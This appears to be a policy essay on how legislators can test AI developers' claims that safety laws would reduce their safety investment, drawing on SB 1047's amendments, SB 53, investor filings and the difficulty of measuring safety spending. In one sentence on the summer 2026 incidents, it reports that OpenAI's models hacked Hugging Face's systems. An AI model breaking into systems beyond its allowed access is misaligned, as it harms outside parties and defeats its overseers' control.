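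But the firm can still credibly say whether the reduction is below or above 30. The government then grants 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A firm whose true figure is exactly 30 wants relief of 40, which is 25 away from either grant, so it has no preference between them. Firms below 30 prefer the smaller grant and firms above 30 prefer the larger one, so both groups tell the truth. If the firm wants at least 25 more than the true amount, even this answer is no longer credible and the government learns nothing. A developer that wants no rule at all is probably in that position.

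### Amounts, budgets and dates

One simple test is whether the developer says how much safety work would be cut, from which budget and when. If a developer says that a clause will take three of its ten biological weapons testers away from testing for six months, that claim can later be proved wrong, which would make it harder for the developer to persuade the next legislature. A developer that says only that a bill will harm safety has little to lose if it is wrong. Developers should also state what they would have spent without the rule.

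None of the main letters about SB 1047 met this standard. Anthropic came closest when it objected to the 72-hour reporting deadline, because it named the clause, the staff affected and the change it wanted.

A detailed claim can still be wrong, as the estimate of $1,500 a ton was. The test also favours firms that can afford consultants, so a large developer that is bluffing may produce a more detailed forecast than a startup that is telling the truth. Asking for the calculation as well as the result helps with both problems, because outsiders can then question each assumption.

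### What firms tell investors and accountants

A legislator can compare what a developer tells the legislature with what it tells investors. A company that sells shares to the American public must tell buyers about its main risks, and misleading them can bring lawsuits and penalties. Anthropic published a filing with these disclosures in October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 for SpaceX. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that fast-changing AI laws create uncertainty about how it can develop and sell its products. It also said that a serious accident at any developer could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business. Both warnings are about harm to the business rather than to its safety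 work.

The financial figures may be more useful than the list of risks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the company as holding $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. The highest estimate of what New York's law would cost a developer in its first year, about $1.4 million, is about 0.001 per cent of that total. Anthropic has also committed to around $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, so not all of its money is free to spend. Even so, it couldn't plausibly say that paperwork costing this much left it too little money for safety, though it could say that it was short of specialists.

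This test can fail because companies tend to list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Leaving out a risk is legally more dangerous than including one, so finding the same warning in a prospectus and a lobbying letter proves little. A contradiction would be more informative, for instance if a developer told legislators that a rule was ruinous but told investors that it would be cheap to meet.

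The prospectus may leave out safety work for an innocent reason, since a smaller safety budget need not reduce profits. Filings are also slanted. thezvi thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to bear real costs for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company. And some filings are not public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted its filing confidentially in June 2026.

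A developer could instead open its accounts to government accountants sworn to secrecy, which would be riskier for a firm that is bluffing than for an honest one. The accountants could check whether the safety department has to pay for compliance out of a fixed budget, and whether the people who would do the paperwork are the ones who run the tests.

Even an honest firm may refuse to open its accounts because it fears leaks to rivals or plaintiffs' lawyers. The accounts also can't show what the firm would do under a rule that doesn't exist yet. And a firm that knows its accounts will be inspected can relabel ordinary engineers as safety staff.

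### Similar rules and similar firms

A developer's conduct under an existing rule is better evidence than its predictions about a new one. Anthropic published its plan for complying with California's SB 53 on 19 December 2025, two weeks before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to do so. The plan covers how the company tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and how it would respond to an incident.

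This is weak evidence about other developers, because Anthropic had endorsed the law and already had a similar policy. A company that predicted trouble and then complied easily would be more informative.

Voluntary commitments can also serve as a similar rule. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis of the bill, found that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If a developer does follow them, writing them into law should add little work beyond proving that it does. If the developer says the duties would overwhelm its safety team, it's fair to ask whether it was following the procedures.

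The test fails when the two rules differ in the requirements that create the burden. SB 53 doesn't require the outside audits that SB 1047 did, so a developer might find SB 53 easy to follow even if SB 1047 would have been a burden. A developer that complies easily in 2026 may also have been right in 2024 that it wasn't ready.

Comparing developers can help test a claim if their costs are similar. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks* reported that Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 after the August 2024 amendments, while OpenAI opposed it. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, noted that Anthropic did not think the bill would be too hard to comply with. That counts against any claim that a company of this kind couldn't afford to comply, though OpenAI hadn't made that claim.

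A rival's support for a rule can be as self-interested as its opposition. When governments moved to phase out CFCs, the chemical company DuPont cooperated. Harrington and colleagues note that it owned patents on promising substitutes and may have hoped to gain market share.

Agreement among rivals may not mean much either. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator who must decide whether to allow a new technology that may be harmful. The firms know how good it is, and lobbying costs them nothing. New firms earn nothing unless the regulator allows the technology, so any that expects to profit will recommend it, whatever the harm. The established firm already earns money from the old technology and will recommend the new one only if it expects to win the new market too. If all firms are equally likely to have the best product, the established firm will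 recommend the new technology at most half the time with two firms and at most a tenth of the time with ten. More competitors therefore don't give the regulator more useful advice.

Callander and Li give the example of RCA, an established firm that dominated AM radio in the 1930s. RCA told the US communications regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with existing stations and with television. Nobody could test this claim at the time, and the regulator's restrictions delayed FM by more than a decade.

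Safety rules differ from this model because the technology they cover is usually already on sale. But if ten developers would all profit from defeating a rule, hearing the same warning from all ten tells a legislator little more than hearing it from one. A legislator learns more when a firm speaks against its own interest. Anthropic did so in July 2024, when it asked for regulatory incentives to invest in safety while still opposing SB 1047.

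### What happened when California changed SB 1047

If a developer objects to one clause, the government can remove it and see whether the objection ends. SB 1047 is a partial example. Senator Wiener amended the bill heavily on 15 August 2024, and Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table covers the main changes.

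| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | They submit a statement, with no new criminal liability |
| The state could seek fines before any harm occurred | Fines only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
| A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee developers | An existing agency takes over its main duties, under a board of nine |
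| Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety | They must take "reasonable care", a common standard in existing law |
| Developers had to specify their tests before training a model | They must record the specific tests before releasing it |
| People who modified a large model could count as developers | Only those who spend at least $10 million on computing power for it |
| Developers had to charge uniform, public prices | No such duty |
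| Safety protocols and audit reports went to the state | Developers must also publish them, with redactions |
| Guidance for auditors was optional | Binding rules, with fines for auditors who knowingly misreport |

The last two changes made the bill stricter, but most of the others answered specific complaints. CoinGeek reported that Anthropic had particularly objected to the new agency and to lawsuits before any harm had occurred. Under the June text, the fine for a first violation could be up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost excluding labour, or up to $10 million if that cost was $100 million. CalChamber had complained that nobody could test a model before training it, and the bill now called for specific tests later.

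The perjury clause drew the most heated objections. The startup investor Y Combinator, for example, suggested that programmers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings pointed out that perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false, but Wiener still removed the clause.

Wiener said he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders", though not every request, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes had weakened the bill.

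Anthropic changed its position most clearly, from opposition to cautious support. Calvin's list includes no change to the 72-hour deadline, so the company evidently didn't consider the deadline a serious enough problem to oppose the whole bill.

OpenAI's main objection, that frontier models were a federal matter, was one that no change to a state bill could have met.

The legislature passed the bill on 28 and 29 August, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). SIIA and CTA then asked the governor for a veto, arguing that the bill would restrict red teaming, although Wiener had already relaxed the duty to plan tests before training. They didn't say which clause would do this, so Wiener couldn't have fixed it. NetChoice thought the harms were theoretical and objected to having any such law.

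A writer at From the New World who opposed the bill responded to the amendments with new objections. He called them basic and insufficient, said they should have come in April, and accused Wiener of timing them to change the story around the bill. He also said Wiener had merely renamed the Frontier Model Division as the Board of Frontier Models. This was partly fair, because the board remained and grew from five members to nine, but most of the division's work went to another agency or was dropped.

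Some of those who kept opposing the bill after it was amended may have argued in good faith. Suppose one clause costs a firm 10, the rest of the bill costs it 8, and the firm gains 5 because the bill also binds its rivals. The original bill leaves the firm 13 worse off. Removing the clause still leaves it 3 worse off, so its continued opposition is sincere. Firms may also object to new clauses added at the same time, or fear that officials will tighten the rules later.

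Suppose the chance that a firm's claim is true starts at the earlier 30 per cent, and that removing the clause leads half the firms with true claims, and a fifth of the others, to drop their opposition. If a firm continues to oppose the rule, the chance that its claim was true falls to about 21 per cent, which is far from proof of bad faith. If it drops its opposition, the chance rises only to about 52 per cent, because a firm that exaggerated to win a concession may also stop once it gets one. The test works better if the government first asks the firm for a complete list of objections and a promise to support the rule if those objections are met. Anthropic's July letter came fairly close to offering this.

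### Offering firms a choice of rules

A government can also design a rule so that firms gain nothing by exaggerating. Harrington and colleagues credit the economist Evan Kwerel with showing in 1977 how this could work for pollution. His solution combines a pollution tax with permits, which give firms opposite incentives. Firms that expect a tax want to understate the cost of cleaning up so that the government sets a lower tax, while firms that expect to buy permits want to overstate it so that the government issues more permits.

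Suppose each extra ton of pollution does damage equal to the number of tons emitted, and is worth 12 minus that number to the industry. The best level is 6 tons, where both figures equal 6, so the government should sell 6 permits, which will fetch 6 each. If the industry claims that the value is 16 minus the number of tons, the government will sell 8 permits and the price will fall to 4. To prevent this, the government promises to buy back unused permits at a price equal to the damage from the last permitted ton, here 8. The price then can't fall below 8, so the lie raises the price of each permit from 6 to 8. Understating the value doesn't help either, because if the industry claims 8 minus the number of tons, the government will sell only 4 permits and the price will again be 8.

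Permits would be hard to adapt to AI, but a government could let developers either accept a demanding independent audit in return for some protection from lawsuits, or refuse the audit and face full liability. In the following made-up example, the protection reduces damages by 60 per cent, and a careless firm must spend 30 on the audit and repairs to pass.

| Firm | Audit and repairs | Expected damages with protection | Total with audit | Expected damages with full liability | Choice |
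|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with good records | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | Audit |
| Careful, short of specialists | 9 | 4 | 13 | 10 | Full liability |
| Careless, can pay damages | 30 | 4 | 34 | 40 | Audit |
| Careless, judgment-proof | 30 | 1 | 31 | 5 | Full liability |

A government can test the claim by offering developers a choice between an audit and full liability. A developer that says lawsuits would force it to cut safety work can choose the audit, and one that says audits would use up its safety staff can choose full liability. If the complaint is genuine, one of the options should address it. A developer that rejects both has to explain why, and the government learns more from that choice than from the developer's letters objecting to the rule.

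The last row shows how the offer can fail. A judgment-proof firm chooses full liability because it could never pay in full, so its choice looks the same as that of a careful firm short of specialists. If the government required every firm that refused the audit to carry insurance, and insurers could see how careless this firm was, full liability would cost it about 40 and it would choose the audit.

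If a careless firm could pass a lenient audit for 3 without repairing anything, it would pay that 3 plus 16 in reduced damages, instead of 40. Every firm that had good records and could pay damages would then choose the audit, so the choice would reveal little, and the careless firms would be no safer.

A government could also test the claim by offering to excuse a developer from some of the paperwork if it agreed to keep its safety spending, checked by auditors, at the level it said it would choose without the rule. A firm that would have paid for the paperwork out of its safety budget should welcome this offer, while one that had planned to cut the budget anyway would probably refuse. Some honest firms might also refuse, because they expect safety methods to get cheaper and don't want to commit to spending the same amount.

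## Measuring safety investment before and after a rule

Outsiders can check a developer's forecast only if they know how much it invested in safety before and after the rule took effect. Developers publish very little about this. They have made public promises, but a promise doesn't show how much they actually invested, as OpenAI's best-known one illustrates.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

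In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that amount. About half a dozen unnamed sources told him that executives kept refusing the team's requests for chips, including requests for spare capacity between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. In May 2024, after both team leaders resigned, the company disbanded the team and moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other jobs.

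The promise was also too vague to check. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant the full amount every year, a quarter of it each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table applies these readings to an imaginary company that starts with 100 units of computing power and doubles its supply every year. It shows the team's share of the company's total computing power each year.

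| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

On the second reading, the company could keep its promise and still give the team less than 1 per cent of its computing power in the fourth year.

According to the newsletter Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. Old chips do less work per hour than new ones, so even that figure may overstate the team's share of OpenAI's computing power. A share this low in the first year would fit the third reading, but OpenAI closed the team long before the large final instalment would have been due.

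OpenAI's total safety investment may have fallen by less than the team's fate suggests. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, said it would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing, and some of the 25 may have continued safety work elsewhere in the company. Still, the case shows that a firm's promise can be a poor estimate of N, the amount it would invest without a rule. OpenAI fell short of its promise without any new safety law. If a law had taken effect in early 2024, a researcher who used the promised 20 per cent as N would have wrongly attributed to the law a shortfall of at least 18 points that already existed.

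### What can be counted

Money is the obvious measure because a single figure covers chips, salaries and outside testing, but the result depends on whose money is counted. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the year from March 2026, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. The money comes from a larger commitment that also covers research on curing diseases. If OpenAI cut its own safety budget by $100 million while the Foundation gave outside safety researchers $200 million, safety spending would fall in the company's accounts but rise in the two organizations' combined accounts.

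Computing power is easier to measure. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate their computing power, and gave some of the company's own figures. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was about 12 per cent.

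Much research serves both safety and capability, so these percentages depend on how a company classifies it. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell. When work advanced both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and so called its figures conservative. Suppose that 6 units of computing power out of 100 go to pure safety work and another 20 to work that serves both purposes. The company could report 6 per cent by Anthropic's method, 16 per cent if it split the shared work evenly, or 26 per cent if it counted all of it. Moving 3 units from pure safety work to shared work would halve the figure under Anthropic's method, but might do little harm to safety.

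Anthropic also acknowledged that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A team that spent a year consulting experts on biological weapons would therefore hardly show up in the figures. Journalists' descriptions of the figures can also mislead. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that the 6 to 12 per cent went to "safety monitoring", which sounds much narrower than safety research.

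The safety percentage also depends on what is included in the total. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Anthropic's 6 per cent is a share of research alone. If customers used as much computing power as research did, safety would get 3 per cent of the whole. Gan also finds that when a developer takes computing power from customers to use for safety research, it should usually take more early. Its safety share would then decline later, as planned, and people could blame a rule introduced in the meantime. But this is a theoretical result, and nobody knows whether any developer plans this way.

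Counts of safety staff depend heavily on job titles. When Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four developers in early 2026, it had to include people with titles as general as "member of technical staff", according to Mint. The Future of Life Institute asked developers directly how many technical staff worked on their safety teams. Five companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+".

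A headcount also gives everyone equal weight. Mint notes that one person was the main author of the 84-page document that sets out the values Anthropic's model Claude is meant to follow. If a company replaced that person with two junior testers, its headcount would rise.

Safety rules make headcounts even less reliable, because they give companies a reason to hire compliance staff and call them safety staff. Compliance work and safety work can be hard to tell apart. For example, when the Future of Life Institute asked whether developers had a plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, Anthropic replied with a link to its compliance framework.

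Safety's share of staff can fall because the rest of the company grows faster. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, found that sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open positions in about a year, and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. If a company grows from 1,000 to 2,000 employees, mostly by hiring salespeople, and its safety staff grow from 50 to 80, it has 60 per cent more safety staff, but their share has dropped from 5 to 4 per cent.

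A count of published research mainly measures what companies choose to publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it launched a blog in December 2025 for safety research in progress. California's SB 53 took effect just afterward, so OpenAI probably published more safety research around that time even if its researchers did no more work.

The amount of testing can fall for good reasons. One demanding test is to train a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, to see how much harm it could do if misused. OpenAI did this for biology and hacking with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. For GPT-5.5, whose weights it has not released, OpenAI instead tested versions that don't refuse harmful requests. Someone counting tests would see a decline, though OpenAI's reason for the difference is sensible.

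Delaying a release may be the largest safety expense. Suppose a company earns $65 billion a year and a new model would add 10 per cent to that. Holding the model back for two weeks would cost about $250 million in revenue. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic. If each is paid an assumed $1 million a year, the delay would cost about twice their combined annual pay.

A delay between testing and release may not be the company's own choice. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (June 2026), Hashim wrote that the White House had told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and that officials would approve access customer by customer. A researcher who used the time between testing and release as a measure of safety investment would wrongly credit OpenAI with that delay.

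### Comparisons that could reveal a rule's effect

The simplest method is to compare a developer's safety investment before and after a rule takes effect. In an industry growing this fast, safety investment will probably rise with or without the rule, so the comparison can't show what the developer would have invested otherwise.

A better method uses firms outside the rule to estimate how much the covered firms would have grown without it. Suppose that in the year after a rule takes effect, safety staff grow by 30 per cent at covered firms and by 40 per cent at others. If both groups would otherwise have grown equally fast, the rule's estimated effect is minus 10 percentage points, even though the covered firms have more safety staff than before. If a third of the covered firms' growth consists of compliance lawyers, excluding them lowers that growth to 20 per cent and changes the estimated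 effect to minus 20 percentage points.

The result also depends on how fast each group's safety staff was growing before the rule. The covered firms are larger, and large teams often grow more slowly in percentage terms. The last column of the table assumes that the covered firms' safety staff was already growing 20 percentage points a year more slowly than other firms'.

| Who counts as safety staff | Covered firms | Other firms | Effect if growth would have been equal | Effect if covered firms were already slower |
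|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the label | +30% | +40% | −10 points | +10 points |
| Everyone except compliance lawyers | +20% | +40% | −20 points | 0 |

Several years of earlier figures would show which of the last two columns to believe, but developers have not published them.

Job moves between firms can also distort the comparison. Suppose covered and uncovered firms each start with 100 safety staff and would each have reached 135, but five researchers leave covered firms for uncovered ones. The covered firms end up with 130 and the uncovered firms with 140, so the estimated effect is minus 10 percentage points, although the industry employs as many safety staff as it would have without the moves. Even if the rule caused those moves, it reduced growth at the covered firms by only 5 points. The estimate is twice that because each move lowers the covered firms' total and raises the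 total they are compared with.

With so few firms, one company can also determine the result. If five covered firms of equal size average 30 per cent growth, four of them may have grown by 40 per cent while the fifth shrank by 10 per cent, in which case that one company would account for the whole gap.

Researchers often avoid such problems by comparing firms just above and just below a legal threshold, since these should be similar in most other ways. But the method needs many firms on each side, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set one threshold at $500 million of annual revenue, which these companies pass quickly. A firm whose revenue grows tenfold in a year goes from $250 million to $1 billion in about seven months, which is hardly enough time to hire a team. The comparison is also weak at the other threshold, 10²⁶ operations of training computation,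 because a developer can choose to stop just short of it.

Comparing places with and without a rule is harder for AI than for factories, because developers sell much the same model everywhere. SB 53 covers developers outside California, and the EU's rules cover American companies that sell in Europe. The AI Safety Index ranked the French developer Mistral last of nine companies, but this can't show that the EU's strict rules reduce safety work, because Anthropic, which ranked first, has to follow them too. A company that stays out of Europe would make a better comparison, but it would probably also differ from the others in size and products.

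The timing of a fall in safety investment can help show whether a firm was holding back to defeat a bill. If it was, its investment should recover once the rule seems permanent, whereas investment should stay low if the rule really makes safety work less worthwhile. Investment would also recover if the firm had only been waiting to see what the law would require, so a recovery doesn't prove bad faith.

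This test works best if the rule becomes permanent on a known date. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, but Congress could still override it, so a developer might have still hoped to avoid it. Firms also prepare before a law takes effect. Anthropic published its compliance plan in December 2025, so part of the law's effect on the company probably came before January and would not show up in a comparison of December with January.

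### What is known since SB 53 and the EU duties took effect

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and SB 53 since January 2026. No causal study of their effect on safety investment appears to be available, and the public figures could hardly support one. Glass.ai's headcount and Anthropic's computing figures both date from after the laws took effect, and each covers a single point in time. They could serve as a baseline for judging later laws, but they can't show whether these laws raised or lowered safety investment.

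The clearest change is in what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as deadlines in American and European laws approached. The timing suggests that the laws contributed. But the Institute also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. A company can improve such a document without spending much more on safety.

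The Institute's panel of seven experts also graded the companies' practices. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta's overall grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. A law that affected all five in the same way should have moved their grades in the same direction, unless other changes hid its effect. The summer edition added measures of safety incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if it did as much safety work as before.

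### Other explanations for changes in 2026

Revenue growth could hide a rule's negative effect on safety spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew roughly thirtyfold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. A company growing that fast can afford far more safety staff whatever the law requires. If its safety budget would have tripled without a rule but only doubled with one, the rule made the budget a third smaller than it would have been, but outsiders would see only that it had doubled.

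Competition can reduce safety work even when companies have plenty of money, and some company policies explicitly allow for this. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, explicitly or implicitly compared the company's risks with those of competitors' models.

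Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower the safeguards it requires for its own model if a rival releases a similarly dangerous one without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another. Williams and colleagues object that a company can rarely be sure how capable or how well protected a rival's model is. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model would add to them.

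One careless release could lead several companies to weaken their safeguards at almost the same time. If this happened a month after a law took effect, a before-and-after comparison would make the law look responsible. A comparison with firms outside the law might do the same, because the law covers the largest developers, which are also the ones whose policies have clauses about competitors. The companies might not be breaking SB 53, because a developer that uses such a clause is still following its published framework.

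In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

Competition seems to explain Anthropic's decision better than SB 53 does. Anthropic had added a broader clause about competitors to its policy in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added theirs in February and April 2025, all before SB 53 became law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, which makes it less likely that the company rewrote its main policy for legal reasons. SB 53 could still have contributed, since the decision came less than two months after the law took effect, and companies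 have a reason to promise less when the law makes them keep their published promises. Even if it did, a company can weaken a promise to pause without spending any less on safety research.

The security incidents of summer 2026 more directly affected how companies used their resources. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models.

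A pause like this is a safety investment, but it can distort the figures. Suppose a developer uses 6 units of research computing power for safety and 94 for capability, and then halves the capability work. Safety's share rises from 6 to about 11 per cent, though nobody is doing any more safety research. Staff who investigate a hack do add to safety work, but a study that ignored the hack might wrongly credit a law with the increase.

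Staff also left for reasons that had little to do with compliance. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that the following month David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Robinson wrote that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough, which is a complaint about how they are run. At a company with 100 safety staff, four departures would take 4 points off a year's growth, nearly half of the 10-point gap in the earlier example.

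The federal government was changing its own policy at the same time. Hashim describes the White House's decisions on new models in June 2026 as a licensing regime in practice, although it had no defined safety standard. If a developer hired more testers that summer, its headcount could not show whether it was trying to satisfy the White House, California or its customers.

### Tests that become possible in 2027 and 2028

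New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Because it covers the same large developers as SB 53 and imposes similar duties, its effect on total safety investment will probably be too small to detect. But researchers can use it to test Anthropic's warning that a 72-hour deadline for incident reports would distract staff, since New York sets that deadline and California normally allows 15 days.

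To run this test, a developer would have to record how its incident team spends the first three days after each incident, before and after January. If two members of a ten-person team each spent a full day on the report, they would use 2 of the team's 30 working days, or about 7 per cent. A much higher figure would support Anthropic's warning. The incidents compared would have to be similarly serious, and developers would have to start keeping these records before the end of 2026.

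Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028, which should allow a better comparison because developers will start from different positions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's safety framework already includes commitments to outside audits, while Meta still needs to set up a way to audit its own. If audits take staff away from other safety work, the effect should be larger at a company that has to introduce them than at one that already pays for them. With so few companies, the result could only be suggestive, but records of how each company's testers spend their time would make it more convincing.

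Someone also has to collect figures from before the rule. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators see its internal data and monitor measures such as how it allocates computing power. If other developers did the same by the end of 2026, and the evaluators agreed on what counts as safety work, the evaluators would have a full year of comparable figures before the Illinois audits begin.
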